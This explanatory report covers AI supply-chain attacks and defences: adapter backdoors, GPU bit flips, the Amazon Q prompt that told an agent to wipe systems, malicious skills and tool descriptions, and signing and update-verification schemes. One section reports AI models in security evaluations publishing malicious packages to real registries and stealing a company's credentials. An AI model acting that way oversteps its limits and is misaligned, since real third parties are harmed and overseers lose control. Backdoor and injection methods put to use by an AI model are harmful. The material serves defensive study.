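A malicious add-on can add a backdoor to a model whose own file is authentic, so checking the original model's digital signature would not reveal it. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) found that 23 poisoned training examples, about 4% of the data, made a backdoor reliable in a model with 1.5 billion weights, and that 15 or fewer were enough for a model with 7 billion. Accuracy on normal inputs barely changed, so the tests most people run would miss the backdoor.

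These low numbers matter mainly when an honest person uses someone else's data to train an add-on, because an attacker who makes the add-on himself can use as many poisoned examples as he likes.

### Flipping one bit

A computer stores each weight as a row of bits, and a fault in its memory can turn a 0 into a 1. Many models use a 16-bit format called FP16, with one bit for the sign, five for the exponent *e* and ten for the fraction *f*. For ordinary values, the number is:

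(−1)^sign × 2^(*e* − 15) × (1 + *f*/1024)

A weight of 1/64, or about 0.016, is stored with a fraction of zero and an exponent of 9, which is 01001 in binary, because 2^(9 − 15) = 1/64. Flipping the first exponent bit gives 11001, which is 25, so the weight becomes 2^(25 − 15) = 1,024, or 65,536 times as large. Flipping the last bit of the fraction instead would change the weight by only 0.1%.

A layer adds up many products of weights and inputs, so one weight of 1,024 among thousands of small ones can overwhelm the rest of the sum. The wrong result then passes to every later layer. Most weights are well below 2, so their first exponent bit is 0, and flipping it makes them much larger.

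An attacker can cause such a fault without permission to write to the memory. In a Rowhammer attack, a program reads certain rows of memory cells so rapidly that electric charge leaks from neighbouring rows and bits flip there. In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) were the first to do this on a separate graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most AI models. They produced eight bit flips on an Nvidia A6000. Flipping the first exponent bit of one weight reduced accuracy by 56% to 80% in five image-recognition models.

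This attack works only if the attacker can run programs on the same GPU as the victim, which can happen when cloud customers share one. The attacker finds a cell in his own memory that flips easily, then gets the system to place the victim's data there. The researchers also assumed that error correction was off. Error correction stores extra bits that let the GPU repair any single flip in a block of data, and Nvidia recommended turning it on as the main defence.

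Newer attacks have weakened that defence. In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) hit the targeted rows more intensively and caused between 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte on four Nvidia GPU models, compared with 16 in the first attack. With so many flips, two or three sometimes fall in the same block. Error correction can detect two flips but not repair them, and it can miss three altogether. The attack crashed an A6000 with error correction on about once an hour. The GPU also kept running for about 10 milliseconds after detecting a double flip, long enough for an attacker's program to use the corrupted data.

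Recent attacks also aim to do more than lower a model's accuracy. *GPUBreach* (2026) flips bits in the page tables, which record which program each part of the memory belongs to, to read and write all of the GPU's memory. An attacker who achieved this could in principle change any weight to any value, whereas *GPUHammer* depended on finding a suitable memory cell. *GPUThor* showed that attacks on page tables are possible even with error correction on.

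These experiments used workstation GPUs with GDDR6 memory. Data-centre chips such as Nvidia's H100 use another type of memory, so the results don't show how vulnerable the largest commercial models are. If the stored file is intact, reloading the model undoes the damage.

### Access, cost and precision

| Route | Access the attacker needs | Cost or effort | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned web text | The ability to publish text that a developer may collect | Cheap per page, but perhaps 190,000 comments to place 250 | The attacker chooses the trigger and response but can't be sure the model will learn them |
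| Poisoned fine-tuning data | A way to supply examples to the developer | From about 15 to over 1,000 examples in the tests above | High if the backdoor takes hold |
| Subliminal learning | A teacher built on the victim's base model, and a victim who trains on its output | 10,000 examples for a simple preference, up to millions for a backdoor | Low; related traits may change instead |
| Direct editing | The file of weights, and people who will use the altered copy | Little computing | High for one fact, with possible effects on similar ones |
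| Malicious add-on | A user who installs it | One ordinary fine-tuning run | High, and the attacker can test it first |
| Bit flips | Programs running on the same GPU as the model | Considerable expertise | Low for single flips; potentially very high with control of the page tables |

For an attacker with few resources, a malicious add-on or an edited copy of an open model is probably the most practical choice, since he can check that it works and only has to find people who will install it. Poisoned web text could reach far more people through a major developer's model. But the attacker may have to wait months for the developer to train and release that model, and he can't correct his mistakes in the meantime.

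## Tampered updates, extensions and model files

Someone who has altered a model or a program still has to get it onto other people's machines. One way is to include the change in a delivery those people already accept, such as an update to a tool they use every day. Their computers fetch the change and give it the same permissions as the rest of the software, without users having to visit a hostile web page or choose a suspicious download.

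### From source code to automatic update

Programmers usually keep an agent's source code in a shared repository on a site such as GitHub. Anyone can propose a change to an open-source project by submitting a pull request, which a maintainer accepts or rejects. A build service runs tests and turns the code into a package. The project then publishes the package on a registry, such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. When a user installs the package, the installer downloads it and its dependencies (the other packages it needs) and may run a setup script. Many programs later check for new versions and install them automatically.

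Several of these steps rely on access tokens, which are secret codes that let a program act on somebody's account. An attacker can use a stolen one much like a stolen password. Access tokens are unrelated to the tokens a model reads.

| Step | Who could change what the user receives |
|---|---|
| Source code | A maintainer, a thief with a maintainer's access token, or an outsider whose harmful pull request a maintainer accepts |
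| Build | Anyone who can run code on the build service or alter a tool it uses |
| Registry | Anyone with the project's publishing token, or an intruder at the registry itself |
| Download | The maintainers of any dependency, or someone who controls the connection if the installer doesn't check what arrives |
| Installation | The package's own setup script, which can also change other programs' files |
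| Automatic update | Whoever controls one of the earlier steps when the update goes out |

If an attacker tampers with a package at the registry, the public source code stays clean, so reading it won't reveal the problem.

Open models take a shorter path to users. Somebody uploads the weights and a few configuration files to a site such as Hugging Face, and users download them. There may be no build step to attack, but reviewers cannot learn how the model behaves by reading source code.

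### The Amazon Q extension

Amazon Q Developer is an AI assistant for programmers. In July 2025, Amazon shipped an outsider's instructions in an official release of the assistant's extension for Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's code editor. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) traces the breach to an access token with broader permissions than it should have had. The attacker used the token to put malicious code into the extension's repository, and the release process automatically included that code in version 1.84.0.

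A second bulletin from AWS (2025) explains how an outsider could get such a token. AWS's build service, CodeBuild, could automatically build pull requests from strangers, which meant running their code. Code in a hostile pull request could extract the repository's access token from the build machine's memory. If the token allowed changes to the repository, the attacker could make them without a maintainer's approval.

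Zenity Labs' *Reconstructing a timeline for Amazon Q prompt infection* pieces together the next steps from public logs. On 13 July the attacker added a file containing the hostile prompt. Twenty minutes later, the attacker changed the packaging script to fetch this file and substitute it for one of the extension's normal source files. The script made this substitution only in release builds, so tests would run on clean code. Amazon released version 1.84.0 on 17 July.

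The prompt told the agent to return the computer to a "near-factory state" and to delete files and cloud resources, according to 404 Media's *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent*. JFrog's *Amazon Q VS Code Extension Compromised with Malicious Code* (2025) explains that the added function passed the prompt to Amazon's separate command-line agent, which was supposed to work out the commands. The function also started the agent with every tool approved in advance and questions to the user turned off. The extension contained no code for deleting anything, so a scanner looking for known destructive code might have found only a call to a legitimate Amazon program.

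The attack did little harm because the added code contained a syntax error. AWS says that the code failed to execute and changed no customer environments. NVD's *CVE-2025-8217 Detail*, an entry in the US government's database of software flaws, explains more precisely that the code did run when the extension started, but the error blocked its call to the agent. SC Media reports that the hacker claimed to have made the wiper defective on purpose, as a warning about Amazon's security, but nobody has confirmed this claim. Deliberate or not, the attacker's error protected users after Amazon's checks had let the code through.

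The extension had nearly one million installations, according to TechRadar's *Amazon's AI coding agent was hacked*, but that figure covers all versions. AWS's bulletin doesn't include the number of people who received the compromised version, 1.84.0. Amazon released a clean version, 1.85.0, about 31 hours after 1.84.0. It published the bulletin four days later, on the day 404 Media broke the story.

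The hacker said they had submitted a pull request in late June, but Zenity found no activity in the repository that month from the account that later added the prompt. The hacker may have used a different account for this first step of the break-in, which would fit their description of "a random account".

### LiteLLM and Cline

LiteLLM is a library and gateway that lets programs use models from many companies through one interface. In March 2026 an attacker published two altered versions on PyPI. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) identifies Trivy, a security scanner used in the project's builds, as the suspected source of the breach. Attackers had already compromised Trivy, and they apparently used it to steal publishing credentials and then uploaded the packages directly to PyPI. The source code on GitHub was untouched. The malware searched each machine for passwords, cloud credentials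 and other secrets, and sent them to an address that looked like LiteLLM's own.

Users downloaded the altered versions of LiteLLM more than 119,000 times, according to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026). PyPI received the first report 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload and quarantined the packages after 2 hours and 32 minutes. LiteLLM gives a shorter period of about 40 minutes, but PyPI's figure fits the number of downloads better. People normally install LiteLLM about 1,700 times a minute, so there would be only 68,000 downloads in 40 minutes even if every installation fetched an altered version. In 152 minutes there would be about 258,000 installations, and 119,000 is 46% of that.

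PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of installations fetched whatever version was newest. The rest had "pinned" LiteLLM, meaning they asked for a particular version. LiteLLM's official ready-to-run image also pins its dependencies, so the attack didn't affect people who used that image. The number of victims is probably well below 119,000, because automated systems often download the same package repeatedly.

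Pinning a version number did not fully protect users, because until July 2026 somebody with a stolen token could add a new file to an old, trusted PyPI release. Seth Larson of PyPI, whom Willison quotes, knew of no attacker who had done this. PyPI now refuses new files for releases more than 14 days old.

The LiteLLM malware stole secrets and, as far as the two reports describe it, did not change what any AI was told. But the attacker placed it in the program that runs the gateway, which handles requests on their way to the models, so someone with the same access could have rewritten those requests.

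An attack on Cline, an AI coding agent, changed much less code. *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026) describes how somebody used a stolen npm publishing token on 17 February 2026 to release version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program. According to the security advisory reproduced by Miggo, the only change from the previous release was a setup command that also installed OpenClaw, a second agent that users had not asked for. OpenClaw is a legitimate program, so a malware scanner would be unlikely to flag it. Cline's developers published a corrected version about eight hours later.

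AI developers also install other people's packages. In May 2026, attackers compromised TanStack, a widely used set of JavaScript libraries. CyberInsider's *OpenAI confirms exposure in recent Shai-Hulud supply chain attack* (2026) reports that the malware affected two OpenAI employees' devices and exposed some internal credentials. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) says the company found no evidence that its software was changed. The company still replaced the certificates that identify its Mac applications as genuine, because an attacker with such a certificate might be able to pass off a fake application as OpenAI's.

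### Malicious skills

An agent skill is a folder that contains a file of instructions in ordinary language and often some scripts. The model reads the instructions, and the scripts run with the user's permissions, so a malicious skill can attack the agent, the computer or both.

In *Do Not Mention This to the User*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) confirmed that 157 of the 98,380 skills they collected from two community registries in January 2026 were malicious, or 0.16%. They first searched the scripts for suspicious patterns and used GPT-5.2 to help examine the instructions, which left 4,287 candidates. They ran each candidate in an isolated container with fake passwords and watched for signs such as the passwords being sent to an outside address. Two researchers then reviewed the remaining 762 skills by hand. One actor was responsible for 54% of the malicious skills, and the registries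 removed all 157.

The true share may be higher. The researchers did not run the other 94,093 skills, and they stopped each test after 60 seconds, so a skill that acted later could have passed.

The problem was much worse on ClawHub, the registry for OpenClaw skills. *SKILLLITE* (2026) cites a Cisco report of more than 800 malicious skills there, roughly 20% of the registry. A few attackers can produce such a figure by uploading the same attack many times under different names, and *MalSkillBench* (2026) found that the 703 malicious ClawHub skills it examined reflected a few large campaigns. The 20% figure also doesn't measure how likely a user is to install a malicious skill, which depends on how many people download each one.

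Some registries scan skills for malware but miss many malicious ones. *MalSkills* (2026) ran a new detector on about 150,000 skills from seven registries. It flagged 620, and a manual review confirmed 400 of them as malicious, so about a third of the alarms were false. Of the 400 malicious skills, 262 came from three registries that claim to carry out security checks.

Most malicious skills steal data, much as malicious packages do. *MalSkillBench* also describes attacks that have no counterpart in ordinary packages. Two skills, for example, used their descriptive text to redefine the agent's identity and goals, so a user who checked only the scripts would have missed the attack.

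### Instructions in tool descriptions and templates

A tool's description can do the same thing, since the model relies on it to decide when to use the tool and what information to send. Suppose Marta connects her assistant to an outside weather service, and the provider later edits the description to claim that forecasts require her calendar entries. The model may send them, even though nobody has changed the harness, the weights or the program that produces the forecasts.

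Marta may have approved the tool when its description was harmless. An MCP server can change its list of tools during a conversation, so the model may later read a different description from the one she approved. The description may also affect tasks unrelated to the weather, because many harnesses keep every tool's description in the context whether or not the model uses the tool.

Liu and colleagues looked for this kind of manipulation in skills, including text that claimed to override the user's instructions and text hidden in comments or invisible characters. They did not examine MCP servers, so their figures don't show how common hostile tool descriptions are.

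AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) describes a flaw in the software behind several Amazon Q plugins. If a user opened a malicious project and agreed to trust it, the software could automatically run commands from the project's configuration files.

Open models usually come with a chat template, another piece of text that affects every conversation. The template specifies how to turn a list of messages into the single sequence that the model reads, including where to put the role tags. It can contain simple conditions, for example to leave out the tools section if there are no tools.

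An attacker can use such a condition to hide an instruction. For example, the altered template might add a sentence to the system prompt telling the model to recommend a certain brand, but only when the user's message contains the word "laptop". This works much like a backdoor in the weights, but it requires no training and leaves the weights unchanged, so checking them would not reveal it. Unlike the weights, a template is readable, so anyone who opens the file can find the extra sentence.

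### Model files that run code

Some model files can run a program on the user's computer as soon as the user loads them. The best-known example is pickle, Python's standard format for saving objects. PyTorch, a widely used library for building models, has long used pickle to store weights. A pickle file is a list of steps for rebuilding the saved object, and some of those steps make Python call a named function with specified arguments.

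A pickle file can name functions that run when the file is loaded. Such a function might rebuild a matrix of weights from stored numbers, but an attacker can name one that runs a system command instead. The command runs during loading, before the user has typed a prompt, and the file may still produce a model that works normally. Liu and colleagues' scanner treated the use of pickle in a skill's scripts as a possible sign of hidden code.

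Newer versions of PyTorch by default allow only a restricted set of functions and types when they load such files. Safer formats go further and leave out function calls altogether. A file in the safetensors format, for instance, has only two parts after a number giving the length of the first:

1. A header lists each block of numbers with its name, number format, dimensions and position in the file.
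2. The numbers themselves follow, as plain bytes.

A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns in 16-bit format takes up 4,096 × 4,096 × 2 = 33,554,432 bytes. The loading program reads the dimensions, checks them against the space given in the header, and copies the bytes into memory. The format has no instruction for calling a function, so an attacker would need to find a bug in the loading program to run code through the file.

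A model saved in a safe file format may still have a backdoor in its weights or a hostile instruction in its chat template. Some models also come with separate Python files that the user has to run, and these could contain malicious code.

Datasets can carry similar risks if the software that processes them runs code. When OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 during a security evaluation, they used a poisoned dataset to run code on one of its machines, according to CyberScoop.

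### When the outsider is an AI

The attack on Hugging Face led Anthropic to review 141,006 runs of its own security evaluations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in one run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI. The model's task was to break into a fictional company, and its instructions said it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given it access.

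The package was public for about an hour before PyPI's automated security removed it, and it ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company that routinely installs new packages to check them for malware. The package sent that company's credentials to the model, which used them to get further into the company's systems.

Early in the run, the model reasoned that publishing the package would be unacceptable on the real internet, but then concluded it was in a simulation. Anthropic attributes the incident mainly to the faulty setup, but acknowledges that the model went too far. The standard safeguards on its public models were off for the test, and Anthropic says they would have blocked this behaviour.

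OpenAI has also confirmed that its agents used RubyGems, the registry for Ruby software, but describes their tasks as benign. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Swarm Hacks RubyGems Package Manager* reports that the confirmation came after researchers linked the agents to a flood of malicious packages there in May 2026. Neither company's account suggests that the packages altered another AI's memories or programming, but harness code and its dependencies come through the same kinds of registry.

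## Verifying what arrives from a remote source

A computer that receives an update can check whether the file arrived intact, who approved it and whether it is the current version. Suppose a small company makes a scheduling extension for Marta's assistant and releases version 12. The package contains program code, descriptions of two tools, and a list of public holidays on which the assistant shouldn't book appointments. The company's build server sends the package to a download server, and volunteers copy it from there to mirrors, extra servers that share the load. An updater program on Marta's computer then fetches the package from a mirror. Anyone who controls one of these machines could try to substitute a different package.

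### Hashes and signatures

The company first computes the package's hash, a short number that a public procedure derives from the contents. One common procedure, SHA-256, turns a file of any size into 256 bits. Changing a single date in the holiday list changes about half of those bits. Because there are 2²⁵⁶ possible hashes, or about 10⁷⁷, two files practically never share one by chance. Nobody knows how to construct a second file that matches a given hash.

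Marta's updater can hash the file it received and compare the result with the hash the company published. This detects damage in transit, but it doesn't detect tampering by an attacker who can replace both the file and the published hash.

A digital signature solves this problem with a pair of keys. The company keeps the private key secret and uses it to sign. The updater already holds the matching public key and uses it to check. A toy version of RSA, a widely used signature method, shows how this works. The company multiplies two prime numbers, 3 and 11, and publishes the product, 33, together with the number 3. It keeps a third number, 7, secret. If the package's hash is 5, the company computes:

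signature = 5⁷ mod 33 = 14

Here "mod 33" means the remainder after dividing by 33. The updater then raises the signature to the public power:

14³ mod 33 = 5

This equals the hash, so the updater accepts the package. If an attacker alters the package so that its hash becomes 6, the old signature still gives 5, and the updater rejects it. To sign the altered package, the attacker needs the secret 7, which he could work out by factoring 33. Real RSA keys use a product of more than 600 digits, which nobody knows how to factor.

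### Protecting the connection and protecting the file

Many updaters also use an encrypted connection, the same kind that browsers use for web pages. It confirms that the updater has reached the right server and prevents anyone from altering the data on the way. But if an intruder has already replaced the package on the server, the connection will deliver the replacement. A signature on the file itself lets the updater detect tampering wherever it happened, including on a mirror run by a stranger.

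The two methods also differ in how easily someone can steal the key. Samuel, Mathewson and colleagues point out in *Survivable Key Compromise in Software Update Systems* (2010) that a server needs its connection key in memory all the time, where an intruder may find it. The company can keep its signing key on a machine with no network connection. Encrypted connections also depend on certificate authorities, the organisations that certify which key belongs to which server, and a mistake by any of them can put users at risk. For example, VeriSign once issued a certificate in Microsoft's name to an attacker who claimed to work there.

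### What a valid signature does not stop

*A Look In the Mirror* (Cappos, Samuel and colleagues, 2008) examined ten package managers, the programs that install software on Linux and similar systems. An attacker who controlled a mirror could exploit weaknesses in all ten, including the seven that used signatures. The researchers used false credentials to apply to run official mirrors for five software distributions, and all five accepted. Maintainers were already fixing the flaws when the paper appeared, but the same attacks can work against any updater that checks only a package's signature.

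An attacker can send an old version that has a known flaw. According to the University of Arizona's *Attacks on Package Managers*, package managers in effect accepted a signed package forever, even after someone discovered a flaw in it. Suppose version 9 of Marta's extension let any calendar invitation write to the assistant's memory, and the company fixed this in version 10. A hostile mirror could still offer version 9 with its genuine signature. Most package managers will not replace an installed program with an older version, so this attack mainly threatens people installing the program for the first time.

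An attacker can also withhold a new version. In this "freeze attack", the mirror keeps sending the same response it sent last month, so Marta's updater reports that everything is up to date. The attacker then has more time to exploit flaws that the company has already fixed.

If the company signs each file separately, the attacker can mix files from different releases. Marta might receive the code from version 12 with the tool descriptions from version 8, a combination the company never tested or approved. With an open model, the attacker could combine new weights with an old chat template.

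Anyone who steals a signing key can make a valid signature for any file. In August 2008 an intruder broke into the server that signed packages for Fedora, a popular version of Linux. Samuel and colleagues report that Fedora sent users a replacement key in a package signed with the old key, which the intruder might have had. At about the same time, an attacker got Red Hat's signing system to sign malicious versions of OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote computers. Red Hat believed that special hardware had kept the key safe, but this did not protect users because the attacker could get malicious files signed without stealing the key.

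### The Update Framework

Samuel and colleagues designed The Update Framework (TUF) to keep users safe even if some keys are stolen. Developers build it into their own updaters. TUF divides authority to approve an update among four roles, each with its own keys and signed file. The table combines the current TUF specification with the 2010 analysis, which called the snapshot role the "release" role.

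| Role | Contents of its signed file | Where to keep its keys | What a thief could do with this role's keys alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | The public keys of every role, and how many signatures each role needs | Offline | Replace all the other keys and send malicious updates |
| Targets | The hash and size of each package | Offline | Nothing immediately |
| Snapshot | The current version number of each targets file | Offline | Nothing immediately |
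| Timestamp | The hash and version number of the current snapshot file | Online, for automatic signing | Withhold updates until another role's file expires |

When Marta's updater looks for version 12 of the extension, it goes through these steps:

1. It starts from the root file that came with the extension and fetches any newer root files in order. Enough keys from the previous root file and enough from the new one must have signed each of them.
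2. It downloads the timestamp file and checks the signature, the version number and the expiry date. If the version is the same as last time, there is nothing new and the updater stops.
3. It downloads the snapshot file and checks that its hash matches the timestamp file. It then checks the signatures and the expiry date, and that no version number has gone down.
4. It does the same with the targets file, which must be the version listed in the snapshot.
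5. It downloads the package, stopping at the size given in the targets file, and compares the hashes. Only then does it hand the package over for installation.

The updater detects an old release by comparing its version number with the one already installed. On a first installation there is no earlier number to compare, so the updater relies on expiry dates. These dates also limit how long an attacker can withhold an update. If the timestamp file expires after one day, a hostile mirror can keep serving the same file only until then, after which the updater reports a problem. The mirror can still refuse to deliver anything, but the updater will detect this. The snapshot file prevents an attacker from mixing files from different releases because it lists the versions that belong together.

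Dividing signing among separate roles limits what an attacker can do with a stolen key. Unless he has the root keys, he needs the targets, snapshot and timestamp keys together to get a malicious package installed. Many projects sign the snapshot and timestamp files automatically, so an intruder on the server could probably get both of those keys, which leaves the targets keys as the main obstacle. If the company learns of a theft, it signs a new root file without the stolen keys, and updaters stop trusting those keys. Fedora had no such secure way to replace its key in 2008.

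A registry can also authorize each project to sign only its own packages. *Diplomat* (2016) builds on this idea. According to a summary of the paper, an analysis of requests to PyPI found that Diplomat could protect over 99% of users even if an attacker controlled PyPI undetected for a month.

All this takes work from developers, and not everyone thinks every part is worth it. Sigstore's *Why does it need to be so TUF?* calls the regular re-signing "by far the most controversial part" because it addresses a narrow threat. The threat is narrow if an attacker has to intercept a particular user's connection for weeks, but it is broader when strangers run the mirrors, as the five successful applications in 2008 showed. TUF also can't protect the first download. If Marta's first copy of the extension is fake, it comes with the attacker's root keys, and every later check will succeed.

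### Requiring three keys out of five

TUF can require several signatures for one role. Suppose the company gives five employees a root key each and requires any three of them to sign. If each key has a 5% chance of being stolen in a given year, independently of the others, the chance that a thief gets at least three is:

P = 10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.00116

The 10 and the 5 are the numbers of ways to choose three and four keys out of five, respectively. The result is about 0.12%, compared with 5% for a single key.

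Requiring all five signatures would cut the risk of theft to almost nothing, but then losing one key would stop the company from signing. If each employee also had a 5% chance of losing their key, the chance of this happening would be 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. With three out of five, three employees would have to lose their keys, so the chance would be 0.12% again.

The calculation assumes that the thefts of different keys are independent, which is doubtful. The employees may work in the same building, use the same type of security device and fall for the same fraudulent email. They probably also used the same software to generate their keys. Samuel and colleagues mention flaws in key generation that weakened thousands of keys at once, often so badly that an attacker could quickly recover the private key. They say that the risk "cannot be clearly quantified", because nobody knows the probability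 that a given key will be stolen.

Even a small shared risk makes losing several keys much more likely. Suppose each key still has a 5% chance of theft, but one percentage point of that comes from a common flaw that would expose all five keys together. The chance of losing three or more rises to about 1.1%, roughly nine times the earlier figure but still below the 5% risk with a single key. To get most of the benefit of multiple keys, the company's employees should use different devices and software and keep their keys in different places.

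### Signing a model

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) has published a specification for signing all of a model's files together. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) presents it as a way for organisations to verify that a model is authentic and that nobody has tampered with it. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains that the signing program hashes every file and lists the file paths and hashes in a manifest. The developer then signs the manifest, so one signature covers the whole model. If someone later replaces the chat template, for example, its hash will no longer match the one in the manifest.

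Signing protects only the files listed in the manifest. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) says that developers commonly sign the weights but leave out templates and other files that people often modify. The paper's attack uses these unsigned files, and it fails if the developer signs the entire release and the user checks all of it when running the model.

The main user of the specification is NVIDIA, which has signed all the models it publishes in its own catalogue since March 2025, according to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. OpenSSF also describes work with Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and datasets, on a prototype that signs models automatically when someone uploads them. Signatures protect users only if someone checks them, and checking lags behind signing. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* found in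 July 2026 that companies that load models onto their servers still have to arrange the verification by hand.

Whoever verifies a model also has to specify whose signature to expect. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* shows a verification command that requires the signer's identity and the service that confirmed it. Without this requirement, an attacker could sign a tampered model under their own name and the signature would still be valid.

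### Public logs and build records

*Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) describes how Sigstore, a free signing service, lets developers sign files without a long-lived private key. The developer logs in with an existing account, such as one on GitHub, and receives a short-lived certificate. They sign the file, and Sigstore records the signature in a public log. Users can then look for the signature in the log without managing a collection of trusted keys.

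Logs of this kind usually arrange their entries in a tree of hashes. Each hash combines the two below it, so altering an earlier entry changes the hash at the top. Proving that one entry is among a million takes about 20 hashes, because 2²⁰ is just over a million.

An entry in the log proves that somebody with access to a particular account signed a file with a particular hash at a particular time. The log can't prevent an attacker who takes over the account from getting a genuine certificate and signing a malicious package. But doing so leaves a public record, which the account's owner can find if someone monitors the log. The log also doesn't record which registry a file came from. A developer who uploads the same package to two registries produces identical signatures.

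The SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) framework specifies signed records of how a package was built. According to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026), these records include the builder's identity, the build instructions and the hashes of the dependencies. Such a record would probably have helped with LiteLLM, where the attackers apparently uploaded their packages directly to PyPI. An installer that required a record from LiteLLM's own build service would have rejected those packages. A build record would have helped less with the Amazon Q extension, because Amazon's official release process built the compromised version.

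### A signed package can still be false or harmful

A signature shows who approved a package, not whether its contents are true or harmless. If an employee of Marta's extension company enters the wrong date for a holiday, by mistake or on purpose, the company will sign it and every check on Marta's computer will succeed. The same happens if an outsider slips a hostile instruction into a tool description before the company signs it. Even with verification, it is therefore still necessary to limit what genuine but untrusted content can make an agent do.

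A company can read every line of its source code and still sign a harmful product without knowing it. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, showed how this can happen in *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), using a compiler as his example. A compiler is a program that translates source code into an executable file that a computer can run. Compilers are programs too, and developers often use an existing version of a compiler to build the next one.

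Thompson changed a compiler's source code so that when the compiler translated Unix's login program, it added a second password that he knew. He also made the compiler insert both changes whenever it translated its own source code. He built and installed the altered compiler, then deleted his changes from the source. The installed executable still added them to every new version of the compiler built with it. A programmer could read the complete source code of the login program and the compiler without finding anything wrong.

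If the extension company's build server had such a compiler, the company could write clean code and still build and sign a package with a backdoor. The signature and log entry would be valid, and every TUF check would pass. Thompson concluded, "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." He added that he could have used any program that handles other programs, or even the instructions built into a processor.

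### Rebuilding the package independently

One answer to Thompson is to have other people build the package from the same source code and compare hashes. This works only if the build is reproducible, meaning that the same source always gives the same file. Many builds are not, because they include the current time or the name of a folder on the developer's machine. Programmers have removed most of these differences in Debian, a version of Linux. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) cites tests in which over 96% of the packages in one Debian release were reproducible.

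If only the company's compiler is compromised, an outsider who builds the same source with a clean compiler will get a different hash. *CHAINIAC* (Nikitin, Kokoris-Kogias et al., 2017) proposes that a group of independent parties check that a release matches its source and approve it together, so an attacker would have to deceive more than one builder.

But if everyone downloaded the same tampered compiler, they will all produce the same bad package and the hashes will agree. To rule this out, someone needs a second compiler with a different origin. The test has three steps:

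1. Use the second compiler to build the suspect compiler's source code. Call the result X.
2. Use X to build that source code again. Call the result Y.
3. Use the suspect compiler to build the same source code, and compare the result with Y.

File X will differ from the suspect compiler because another program produced it, but it should behave as the source code specifies. If the suspect compiler is honest and its builds are reproducible, the two files in the last step will be identical. A compiler like Thompson's would insert its hidden changes into only one of them. The test could still miss the trick if both compilers contained it, but an attacker would have to compromise two unrelated projects.

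Rebuilding a package shows whether it matches its source code and build instructions, but doesn't detect malicious changes to either. It would have exposed the altered LiteLLM packages because the public source code was clean. In the Amazon Q case, the attacker changed the packaging script, so anyone who followed that script for a release build would probably have reproduced the malicious extension.

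### Rebuilding a model

Nobody can check a large model's weights this way without repeating the training, which few organisations can afford. Retraining may also give slightly different weights, because small rounding differences build up. Even a simple conversion is currently difficult to check. People who run open models on their own computers usually download a quantized version, which stores each weight in fewer bits. A model with 13 billion weights takes up 26 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and about 6.5 at 4 bits. A third party often makes this version, so the original developer's signature doesn't cover it. The third party can sign its own file, but Liu and Tsai note that a dishonest one could also put a valid signature on a backdoored file.

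Liu and Tsai examined the 200 most downloaded collections of such files on Hugging Face in August 2026, of which 198 contained a suitable model file. None recorded all the information needed to reproduce a file exactly. In every case, the missing information was how the file's maker had built the conversion program, which affects rounding.

Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and calculates 1.23 × 4.56 − 5.60. If it rounds the product first, it gets 5.61 − 5.60 = 0.01. Some processors can do both operations in one step and round only at the end, which gives 0.0088. A conversion program that combines the operations this way may produce slightly different quantized weights, which completely changes the file's hash.

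The figure of 0 out of 198 reflects poor records and doesn't mean the files can't be reproduced. When Liu and Tsai tried to rebuild eight files from four of the collections, the published descriptions were enough for only one. After they supplied two missing details, the rounding setting and the number format used for each part of the model, they reproduced seven of the eight exactly on one common type of processor. In a separate test, turning off the rounding shortcut produced identical files on two types of processor and barely affected the quality of the model's predictions, raising perplexity by 0.06%.

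Liu and Tsai found that accepting a file that nearly matches the rebuilt one leaves room for tampering. Random changes to as many as about 0.2% of the weights could pass as ordinary rounding differences, and a change aimed at a specific part of the model could escape their statistical test altogether. Even requiring an exact match can miss a backdoor that was already in the original weights, because an untampered conversion may carry it into both files.

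### Checking a model on somebody else's computer

Marta can hash a file on her own computer, but not a model that runs on a provider's server. Hardware attestation is meant for this situation. It relies on a protected part of a chip, with a secret key that only this part can use. Typically, the person checking sends a new random number. The chip hashes the software and the weights as they load, then signs a report containing the hashes and the random number. The person checks the signature with the manufacturer's public key and compares the hashes with those of the approved version. The random number prevents the provider from reusing an old report.

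If the chip works as intended, the report proves that a particular program and model were loaded on a genuine chip, which a signature on a file can't prove. But the person checking has to trust the manufacturer and know which hashes to expect. The report covers only what the chip measured. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) criticises existing checks for covering only the model and not the drivers and software libraries it depends on. If the chip hashes the weights only when they load, the report won't reveal a Rowhammer attack that flips bits in them later.

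An agent's memory store is harder to check by any of these methods because it changes during normal use. The developer of Marta's assistant can publish the correct hash of the harness but not of her notes, because nobody knows in advance what they will contain. A report covering only the harness and the weights would look the same whether her memory store was clean or poisoned.

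## Limiting what untrusted data can change

An agent has to read a lot of text that it can't verify. Marta's assistant can check the signature on an extension before installing it, but a signature can't show whether a restaurant review is honest or a stranger's email is accurate. If the assistant refused to read unverified text, it couldn't summarise her mail or search the web.

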